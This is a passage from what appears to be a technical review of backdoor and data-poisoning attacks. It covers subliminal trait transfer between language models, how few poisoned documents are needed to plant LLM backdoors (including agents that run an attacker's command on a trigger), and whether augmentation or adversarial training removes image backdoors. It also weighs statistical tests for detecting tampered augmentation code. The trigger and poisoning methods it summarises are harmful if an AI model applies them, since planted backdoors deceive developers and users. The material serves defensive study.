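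A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher changes only the second weight, to 1. Suppose questions about animals correspond to the input (0, 1), and number lists to (1, 1). The teacher now outputs 1 on number lists. Training the student to output 1 on the same lists raises both its weights equally by gradient descent, to 0.5 each. The student then outputs 0.5 on questions about animals, so it has picked up half of the teacher's trait without being trained on any such questions.

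The example works because the second weight does the same thing in both models. In a model with a different starting point, that weight might do something else, and the same training would then change some other behaviour. This fits the experiments, in which subliminal learning generally needs a teacher and student built from the same base model.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor can pass this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names or French. On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0.0% of the others. For female names that the teacher had not been trained on, the rate was 20.2%.

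The teacher answered in French 95.5% of the time, but its three students did so only 15.0% to 38.8% of the time. Besides the text, these students received the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens at each step. Someone who downloads a finished dataset doesn't have those probabilities. A student that saw only the generated numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate of French answers reached 17.0% shortly before ending at 8.5%.

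Researchers dispute how common the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their main experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. When the standing instructions were the same in training and testing, one student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When the instructions were left out of testing, the highest figure was 13.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their backdoor result doesn't refute the argument that the effect depends on it.

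Other work finds the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, even after references to the trait were filtered out, and proposes a method for detecting and preventing it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the student learned from faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when they contradicted the preference. Because the transfer doesn't depend on content, content filtering can't stop it, so the paper recommends recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly.

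The risk looks small for image augmentation. A ResNet and the diffusion model that generates its training pictures don't share a starting point, so there is little reason to expect a trait to pass between them in this way. These experiments describe the situation of a developer who fine-tunes a language model on text written by another version of the same model.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

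Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large amount of clean data mostly doesn't dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough to install it at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

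The figure of 250 is specific to that backdoor and that kind of training. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to misuse software tools when triggered, in 161 runs with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. It also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

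Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but left open whether one planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that one can. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

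Given these counts, the low rates of poisoned text found by Liang and colleagues are less reassuring. If 0.1% of generated answers are poisoned, a developer who generates 5,000 has about five bad examples, but one who generates a million has about 1,000, in the range where the backdoors in *SilentCall* began to work. More clean answers in the same dataset would not offset them. The poisoned answers might still do less harm than their number suggests, because an answer teaches the next model a backdoor only if the trigger appears alongside the bad behaviour, and answers to ordinary questions will often contain one without the other.

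## Whether augmentation removes backdoors

Adding clean examples does little to dilute a backdoor, but augmentation might weaken one by altering the trigger. The reasoning is that a network learns a backdoor only if it repeatedly sees a consistent trigger alongside the target class, and random transforms cut, fade or move the trigger so that it is no longer consistent. Clean accuracy should survive because the objects in the pictures stay recognisable.

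### How consistent a trigger has to be

Backdoors can work even when the trigger varies a fair amount. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), put a small sticker on CIFAR-10 training images without changing their labels. The attack success rate was 64.1% when the sticker was always in the same corner, and still 31.4% when it was in a random corner of each image.

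An attacker can also use a stronger trigger than the one the network was trained on. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained networks on a faint pattern and tested them with a fully visible one. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test images, the visible one worked on nearly all of them. A transform that only weakens the trigger during training may therefore leave a usable backdoor.

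### Cutting up the trigger

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) made the best-known case for augmentation as a defence in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images of one class, again keeping the labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18. The table shows percentages averaged over four runs.

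| Training | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 85 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixup | 100 | 85 | 42 | 95 |
| CutMix | 36 | 94 | 23 | 95 |

CutMix helped much more than mixup. Suppose the patched class is "truck", and mixup blends 70% of a patched truck with 30% of a deer. The patch fades to 70% of its strength and the label becomes 70% truck, so the strength of the patch still predicts the label. If CutMix pastes a piece of the deer over 30% of the truck and happens to cover the patch, the label is still 70% truck but the patch is gone, so the network has to recognise the truck itself.

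The nine-point rise in clean accuracy is mostly a recovery from damage done by the attack. When every truck in the training set has a patch, the network can rely on the patch and fail on trucks without one, which make up a tenth of the test set. Turner and colleagues saw this failure when they poisoned a whole class. When only 10% of the class was patched, CutMix raised accuracy by one point.

CutMix also left clean-label backdoors that worked on roughly a quarter to a third of triggered images. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), found that mixup and CutMix weakened clean-label attacks but did far less against dirty-label ones. This is probably because a patched image of a frog labelled "airplane" contains nothing except the patch that can explain the label, so training pushes the network more strongly to learn the patch.

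An attacker who expects augmentation can also prepare for it. Borgnia and colleagues tested this with a different kind of poisoning, which makes the network misclassify one chosen image. Mixup cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, but the rate rose to 72% when the attacker designed the poison using a network trained with mixup. They didn't test backdoors designed this way.

### Transforming the inputs as well

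In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) started with a network that already had a backdoor. They searched 71 transforms for ones that disrupt triggers while keeping clean images recognisable, and kept six. Three distort the image's geometry, and three smooth it with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The best single transform still left an average attack success rate of 58.3%, so they combined transforms.

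Their defence has two stages. First, the developer applies all six transforms to 10,000 clean images and trains the network on the results for five epochs. Then, when the network is in use, a program applies three of the transforms to every input before classification. The table gives averages, in per cent, over the three attacks that guided the search.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
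|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Transform the inputs only (all six transforms) | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| Retrain on transformed images only | 82.8 | 16.7 |
| Both stages | 84.8 | 9.0 |

Transforming only the inputs greatly reduced clean accuracy because the network had never trained on distorted pictures. Retraining alone looked promising in these three cases, but an attack using a square trigger on photographs of celebrities still succeeded every time. Combining retraining with input transformation reduced that attack's success rate to 1.5%.

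The full defence cut the average success rate of the eight attacks from 95.4% to 5.3%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. Five of the eight attacks were not used in the search. Each score comes from only 200 images, but the drop in attack success is far too large to be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that transforms can break the link between a trigger and a class, but they don't show that augmenting a poisoned training set is enough, because the defence needs 10,000 images the developer trusts. That is a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set and nearly as many as the 11,070 in the celebrity training set. Qiu and colleagues also exclude triggers that are ordinary objects, such as a particular pair of glasses, because transforms that preserve the rest of the picture preserve the glasses too.

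### Triggers that survive the transforms

Some triggers look the same after augmentation. Turner and colleagues trained networks with random flips and with crops that shift the picture by up to two pixels. A trigger pattern in one corner became essentially ineffective, but a pattern repeated in all four corners still worked.

Suppose the pattern is 3 by 3 pixels and every shift from −2 to 2 pixels is equally likely in each direction. A pattern in one corner stays whole for three of the five horizontal shifts and three of the five vertical ones, or 36% of the time. Flips move half of these whole patterns to the opposite side, so only 18% of the training copies show the whole pattern on its original side. If every corner has a mirrored copy, a flip leaves the arrangement of patterns unchanged, and at least one copy stays whole after any shift.

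Augmentation made both the four-corner attack and *Flareon*'s class-specific warps more successful. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest that this happens because the network relies more on the trigger when the images are harder to classify.

Flips and crops don't reliably stop even a backdoor triggered by a simple patch. In an earlier, 2022 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues used both in ordinary training, and a clean-label attack with a 3-by-3 checkerboard still succeeded on 100% of triggered images.

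A transform can also be the trigger, as in the rotation attack by Rance and colleagues. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, tested whether random rotations during training protect against such an attack. They added about ten rotated stop signs, labelled as 20 km/h speed limits, to some 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of rotated stop signs that the network then classified as speed limits.

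| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
| Up to 15° either way | 0.00 | 65.92 | 85.92 | 89.62 |
| Up to 30° either way | 0.00 | 0.00 | 72.59 | 97.40 |
| Up to 45° either way | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 93.70 |

Random rotation removed the backdoor completely when its range included the trigger angle, and clean accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%. With that range, the network trains on many correctly labelled stop signs at the trigger angle, which outweigh the ten poisoned ones. Triggers outside the range kept working and sometimes became more effective.

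The zeros don't show that the backdoor is gone, because the program rotates the poisoned signs too. If the trigger is a 30° rotation and the program then rotates signs randomly by up to 45° either way, the poisoned signs end up between −15° and 75°, while upright clean signs end up between −45° and 45°. Nearly all the training signs between 45° and 75° are therefore poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested every angle in a variant of the attack that poisoned signs of many classes. The attack no longer worked at 30°, but it now succeeded at least half the time at 65°–80°, rather than at 25°–45°. A test at only the original angle would have missed the backdoor.

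Rotating training images by any angle up to a full turn brought the attack's success rate close to zero in every case. Wu and colleagues argue that this usually lowers accuracy on clean images, particularly for traffic signs, where a large rotation can change a sign's meaning. The assumption that augmentation preserves accuracy then fails for the same reason as with the rotated 6.

Random rotation also did little to protect object detectors, which locate objects within a larger scene. Wu and colleagues trained a detector to label a tilted bottle as a person. When the trigger was a 15° tilt, random rotations of up to 45° lowered the attack's success only from 99.0% to 94.2%, while the share of upright bottles the detector recognised fell from 69.0% to 28.3%. They suggest that rotating a whole photograph doesn't change the angle between the bottle and its surroundings, so the detector can still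 use that angle as the trigger.

### When the augmentation code is the source

Augmentation can distort a backdoor trigger only if the trigger is already in the image when the transforms run. Poisoned photographs and images from a tampered generator already contain the trigger, so trustworthy augmentation can still distort it. A tampered augmentation routine may add the trigger after the other transforms have finished, when they can no longer affect it.

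Running the trusted transforms last doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the attacks by Rance and colleagues, the trigger is a blur, and a blurred photograph stays blurred when it is flipped or cropped. An attacker can also tamper with the defence itself. CutMix did best in the experiments by Borgnia and colleagues, yet a tampered version of it can plant a backdoor. Rance and colleagues therefore urge developers to inspect any external augmentation code.

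### Adversarial training and the size of the trigger

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to backdoors, even though it teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes, as it does when a trigger is added. They added stickers as triggers to 5% of the training images, left the labels correct (a clean-label attack), and compared ordinary with adversarial training.

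| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 55.5 |

They attribute the increase to the features that adversarial training favours. With a bound of 8/255, the attack can erase faint cues that an ordinary network would use, so the network comes to depend on stronger ones, such as the sticker. The attack can lower a white pixel's intensity only from 255 to 247, so the sticker remains a reliable sign of the target class.

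The meta-review from NeurIPS, which published the paper, favours the view that robust networks rely on different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. This is a narrower conclusion than a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

Gao and colleagues showed that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of perturbation and its bound. Besides the usual changes to colour intensities, they tried spatial adversarial training, in which the attack moves pixels. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for the checkerboard patch and for a cartoon picture blended faintly into the whole image. The random perturbations lower clean accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones do.

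| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Patch | Adversarial spatial changes | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |
| Blended picture | Adversarial colour changes, 4/255 | 87.17 | 4.56 |

Each method worked best against one kind of trigger. Shifting pixels breaks up a small patch but leaves a large blended picture mostly recognisable, and spatial training reduced the blended attack's success only to about 80%. Small colour changes can hide a faint pattern but not a solid patch. At 10% opacity, a blended pattern 40 levels brighter than the photograph changes a pixel by only 4 levels, which a perturbation of 4/255 can cancel. A patch may change the same pixel by 200 levels, which is too much for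 that perturbation to cancel.

Even colour changes stopped the patch when the bound was large enough. The patch's success rate rose with the bound to 100% at 12/255, as the results of Weng and colleagues would suggest, but fell close to zero at 16/255, where clean accuracy was only about 70%.

A developer doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial and colour perturbations. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to 56.18%. These are large losses for a developer who has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

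They also designed an attack against adversarial training with colour changes, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the same attack never succeeded more than 49% of the time against ordinary training, so this was a weak test of what a capable attacker could do.

Other results are equally divided. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the amount of poison increased, the adversarially trained network's error on its training data rose from 2% to 33%, while its test error rose only from 2% to 6%. The network apparently failed to fit the poisoned examples and so never learned the backdoor. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to poisoning and reports strong protection, but Gao and colleagues call that protection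 unsatisfactory. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still says the literature generally finds that adversarial training makes networks more vulnerable to backdoors.

The rule that colour perturbations stop faint triggers also does not hold for some newer attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improved robust accuracy for three architectures but did not lower Grond's attack success rate. A network can therefore resist ordinary adversarial examples and still have a working backdoor.

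### When the defence works

Most of this evidence comes from older attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against outdated dirty-label attacks, and almost never against attackers who knew the defence. When the review's team tested 15 defences of various kinds on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially, contradicting published claims. The successes of CutMix and *DeepSweep* likewise show only that these methods work against particular triggers.

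Augmentation is most likely to remove a backdoor when the developer controls the augmentation code and the trigger enters the data before that code runs. The transforms must then either destroy the trigger, as CutMix can do to a patch, or produce so many correctly labelled examples of it that it stops predicting the target class, as random rotation did for tilted stop signs. They must also leave the correct labels of ordinary images unchanged. A trigger that the transforms leave intact may become more effective.

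The share of the data that is poisoned also matters. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues found that spatial adversarial training with a fairly large bound handled most dirty-label patch attacks but not one that poisoned 10% of the data. Their combined method greatly reduced, but didn't eliminate, attack success at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. A low poisoning rate offers little protection if the defence doesn't suit the trigger. Weng and colleagues' attack, which put stickers on only 1% of CIFAR-10 images, succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

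A developer can find out who wrote the augmentation code, but usually cannot tell how much of the data is poisoned or what the trigger looks like. Combining several kinds of transform covers more of the possible triggers, but clean accuracy falls further as more are added. A low attack success rate for one suspected trigger is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, since the rotation backdoor that vanished at 30° was still present at 70°.

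## What accuracy figures and learning curves can tell apart

A developer who distrusts an augmentation library can train a few networks with it and compare their scores with those of networks trained without it. This can reveal a harmful transform or robust overfitting, but networks trained with a backdoored library can score almost as well as those trained with a good one.

### A three-way comparison

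The developer trains the same network in three ways: without augmentation, with a trusted reference version of the augmentation, and with the version in question. If the version in question is a downloaded copy of RandAugment, the reference is a copy from a source the developer trusts, run with the same settings. All three runs must use the same training images, learning-rate schedule and number of parameter updates.

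Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random number generator, so it determines the network's initial parameters, the order of the images and the random transforms. Two runs on a graphics processor may differ even with the same seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to allow for variation between runs because eliminating it is often impractical.

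For every run, the developer records clean accuracy overall and for each class. If the network also has to resist adversarial examples, the developer repeats the comparison with adversarial training and measures robust accuracy on held-out images at each checkpoint. Ordinary training leaves robust accuracy near zero, so its robust accuracy curve can't be used to compare the runs. The held-out images should be separate from the final test images. Rice and colleagues urge researchers to choose checkpoints with a validation set and to examine the learning curves.

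These are the patterns to expect:

| Outcome | Clean accuracy, against no augmentation | Clean accuracy, against the trusted version | Accuracy by class | Robust accuracy during adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Higher | About equal, or higher | Most classes improve or hold | No typical change |
| Label or class-level harm | Lower, or higher only on average | Lower, unless the trusted version has the same flaw | Some classes fall | No typical change |
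| Robust overfitting | Usually steady late in training | About equal | Usually steady | Peaks, then falls on held-out images while rising on training images |
| Backdoor | Often higher | About equal, or slightly lower | Often little change | No typical change |

The rows for a real gain and a backdoor are nearly the same.

### Reading the patterns

Scores for single classes can reveal harm that the average hides, but they are noisier. With 1,000 test images per class, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A developer who tests ten classes separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If a class's accuracy falls in every run, and the model mostly mislabels its images as one similar class, that is better evidence of harm than a single low score.

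Wrong labels do not always lower accuracy either. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two kinds of tampering on 8,000 MNIST digits: giving a share of the images random wrong labels, and planting a white-square backdoor with 0 as the target class. The table shows percentages when they altered 20% of the training set.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success, backdoor |
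|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05 | 83.00 | 89.80 | 98.84 |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 79.05 | 82.85 | 99.56 |
| Random forest | 94.75 | 94.00 | 94.25 | 100.00 |

Clean accuracy reveals bad labels only if the classifier is sensitive to them. As expected, wrong labels lowered the first two classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 7 points, and the backdoor lowered it by about a point or less. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost only 0.75 points with a fifth of its labels wrong. Its score comes from one run on 2,000 test images and has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so that loss could be chance.

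Robust overfitting has the most distinctive pattern, because there is no particular reason for a harmful transform to lower only robust accuracy, and only late in training. However, clean accuracy sometimes falls too. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a bound on the total size of the perturbation instead of on the change to each colour intensity, robust error rose from 53.6% to 58.2% and clean error rose from 15.7% to 33.9%.

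A short training run can also end before robust test accuracy starts to fall. In the same study, 50 epochs of single-step adversarial training, with a learning rate that rose and then decreased, finished close to the best result of a 200-epoch run. With more epochs, robust overfitting appeared.

A sudden collapse in accuracy under PGD, even on training images, points to catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share a tendency to over-memorise certain training patterns. The three look different on a learning curve, however, so the curves can still help diagnose which one has occurred.

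### How small a difference is detectable

In *Flareon*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92.26% without augmentation, 96.14% with RandAugment and 95.35% with a backdoored version of RandAugment. A developer who compared the backdoored version only with no augmentation would see a gain of 3.09 points. Comparing it with the trusted version would show a shortfall of only 0.79 points, or 79 images in 10,000.

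To judge whether a gap of this size could be chance, the developer needs to know how much accuracy varies between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The scores averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the luckiest run beat the unluckiest by 1.4. With that spread and k seeds per version, the difference between two average scores has a standard error of

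$$0.15\,\sqrt{2/k}\ \text{points}$$

For single runs, the standard error of the gap is 0.21 points, so a gap of 0.79 points is almost four standard errors. With three seeds per version, the standard error is 0.12 points. The developer has to estimate the spread from the same six runs, so a standard t-test at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors, or about 0.34 points, which the *Flareon* gap would easily exceed.

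Some researchers instead match runs by seed and analyse the differences within each pair. With only three pairs, the significance threshold rises to 4.30 standard errors, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) notes. Matching helps only if runs with the same seed tend to do well or badly together. That is doubtful here, because Jordan confirmed that even a tiny change at the start of training leads to very different networks.

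Counting which version does better in each pair is a weaker test still. If one version does better in all three pairs, the two-sided p-value is 0.25, however large the differences are. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with only six, the same version must do better in all of them.

The test images are another source of error. Suppose each version is trained once, both networks classify the same images, and exactly one of them is right on a share q of those images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the 5% level, the developer needs about

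$$\text{test images} \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{\Delta^2}$$

Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, so q is probably around 4% here. For a gap of 0.79 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.0079², or about 5,000 images.

*Flareon* also reports results for three other networks, two of which had much smaller gaps. The next table shows how many seeds or test images it would take to detect each gap with 80% probability. The seed counts assume Jordan's standard deviation and a fixed test set, and the image counts assume one run per version.

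| Network | Clean accuracy, untampered → backdoored (%) | Attack success (%) | Gap (points) | Seeds per version | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.14 → 95.35 | 94.12 | 0.79 | 3 | 5,000 |
| MobileNet V2 | 95.34 → 94.59 | 97.28 | 0.75 | 3 | 5,600 |
| SENet-18 | 95.37 → 95.12 | 94.35 | 0.25 | 7 | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.04 → 95.83 | 94.15 | 0.21 | 9 | 71,000 |

Running more seeds and testing on more images reduce different sources of error. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, explain that more runs on one test set give a more precise estimate of the difference between versions on those images, but can't correct for a test set that happens to favour one version. A larger test set corrects for that but doesn't remove any real differences in quality between seeds.

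For CIFAR-10, those real differences seem to be small. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would vary between seeds by only about 0.03 points, so most of the 0.15 comes from the limited test set. Choosing the seed with the highest test accuracy therefore barely improves accuracy on new images. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

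Small test sets are a bigger problem in specialised applications. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four seeds per setting but only 31 test photographs. It warns that its intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of photographs.

The seed counts in the table also depend on the training setup. Doubling the standard deviation would roughly quadruple the number of seeds needed to detect the smaller gaps. In an experiment with 500 seeds, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91.0%. Training without augmentation may need extra runs. Jordan found that networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as equally accurate networks trained on only a fifth of the images.

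A developer can measure the spread across seeds directly. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many runs are needed to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Knopov and Shvai found that using the pilot's own estimate of the variance in this calculation often leads to too few runs, and that an upper confidence bound on the variance works better.

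### What a gap does and doesn't prove

A statistically significant gap in accuracy is not necessarily evidence of tampering. Untampered CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 94.43% in Rance and colleagues' experiments and 96.14% in *Flareon*'s, so ordinary differences in training can change accuracy more than the backdoor did. If the suspect code is supposed to be an exact copy of a trusted version and runs with the same settings, a repeatable gap of 0.79 points needs an explanation. If it is a new augmentation method with no trusted copy, the developer can compare it only with similar methods, and the same gap could easily come from tuning.

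The lack of a significant gap also does not prove that two versions perform equally well, because the test may have had too few runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. In one of their case studies, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of passing, and an 80% chance required twelve runs per method even if the methods were identical. With Jordan's spread and a margin of 0.2 points, a developer would need about eleven seeds per version.

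Passing would show only that the two versions perform about equally on clean images, which doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Measuring robust accuracy reliably

A robust accuracy figure is too high if the test attack misses perturbations that would fool the network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on 49 published networks. For all but one, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

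Such errors can reverse a comparison. A network by Rice and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, and one by Zhang and Xu had 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, the Rice network scored 53.42% and the Zhang and Xu network scored 36.45%.

One cause is a vanishing gradient. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one scores 1 point higher, which gives it a probability of 73%. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, but the lead becomes 100 points and the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In this form of gradient masking, the network looks robust but is no harder to fool.

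AutoAttack avoids this by also using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

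AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other using a variant of the loss above that targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

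Using a variety of attacks matters because the results can differ widely. One network had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the attack with the other loss. Another lost no accuracy to the third attack but fell from 79.28% to 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses random search. Lower accuracy under random search than under gradient-based attacks suggests that the gradients are misleading.

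Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger ones exist. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, built sets of attacks automatically and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. In a widely used checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues recommend using diverse attacks, designing attacks for the particular defence, and checking that each has run long enough to converge. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against using ready-made attack implementations without validating them.

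Running AutoAttack at every checkpoint would take a lot of computation, so a reasonable compromise is to use PGD for the learning curve and run AutoAttack only on the best and last checkpoints. This also tests whether the late fall is as large as it appears, since PGD exaggerated it in the experiments by Robey and colleagues. Familiar training methods need the same check, because *Auto-ART* describes work showing that even TRADES can mask gradients with some settings.

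Robustness may also vary more between seeds than clean accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to try to prove that no perturbation within a set bound could change the network's answer. At one bound, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 points. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.057 points, partly because they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. Adversarial training, which they didn't use, might give more consistent results, but a robustness comparison based on one seed is hard to trust.

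### When the patterns mislead

Some backdoors lower accuracy so much that they look like badly chosen transforms. *Flareon* also tested triggers that add a fixed pattern to the pixels instead of warping the image. They worked on 99.42% of triggered images, but clean accuracy was 88.27%, about 4 points below training without augmentation. A developer can't tell from these figures whether malice or a mistake caused the loss. Developers who reject the augmentation and retrain are safe from this backdoor either way, but those who blame a bad setting and keep using the rest of the library may not be.

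Robust overfitting can also distract a developer from a backdoor in the same network. Adversarial training, which causes robust overfitting, can make some backdoors more effective. A developer who sees robust accuracy fall late in training can correctly attribute the whole fall to robust overfitting and fix it by keeping an earlier checkpoint, but that checkpoint may still contain the backdoor. Networks trained with the trusted augmentation can show the same late fall, so the developer might see no reason to look further even after the three-way comparison.

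## Tests for a hidden backdoor and their limits

Measuring accuracy can't rule out a backdoor, so a developer has to look for evidence in the augmentation code, the generator, the augmented batches, the training data or the finished model. Each check can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor has left a trace in the part being examined.

### Code and generators

The easiest check is to confirm that the installed code is the code the developer meant to install. Pinning a package fixes its exact version and, ideally, its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the hash is pinned, the installer rejects any file with a different one. This stops anyone from swapping the file later, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was malicious from the start. A digital signature identifies who published a file or which build system produced it, but it doesn't guarantee that the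 file is harmless.

Attackers have compromised well-known machine-learning packages. For several days in late December 2022, people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on Linux could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. The attacker had uploaded it to PyPI, Python's public package index, under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, and the installer used the public copy instead of the genuine one. According to the PyTorch team, the package sent system information and private files, including login keys, to an outside server. Pinning the genuine component's hash would have blocked the malicious package.

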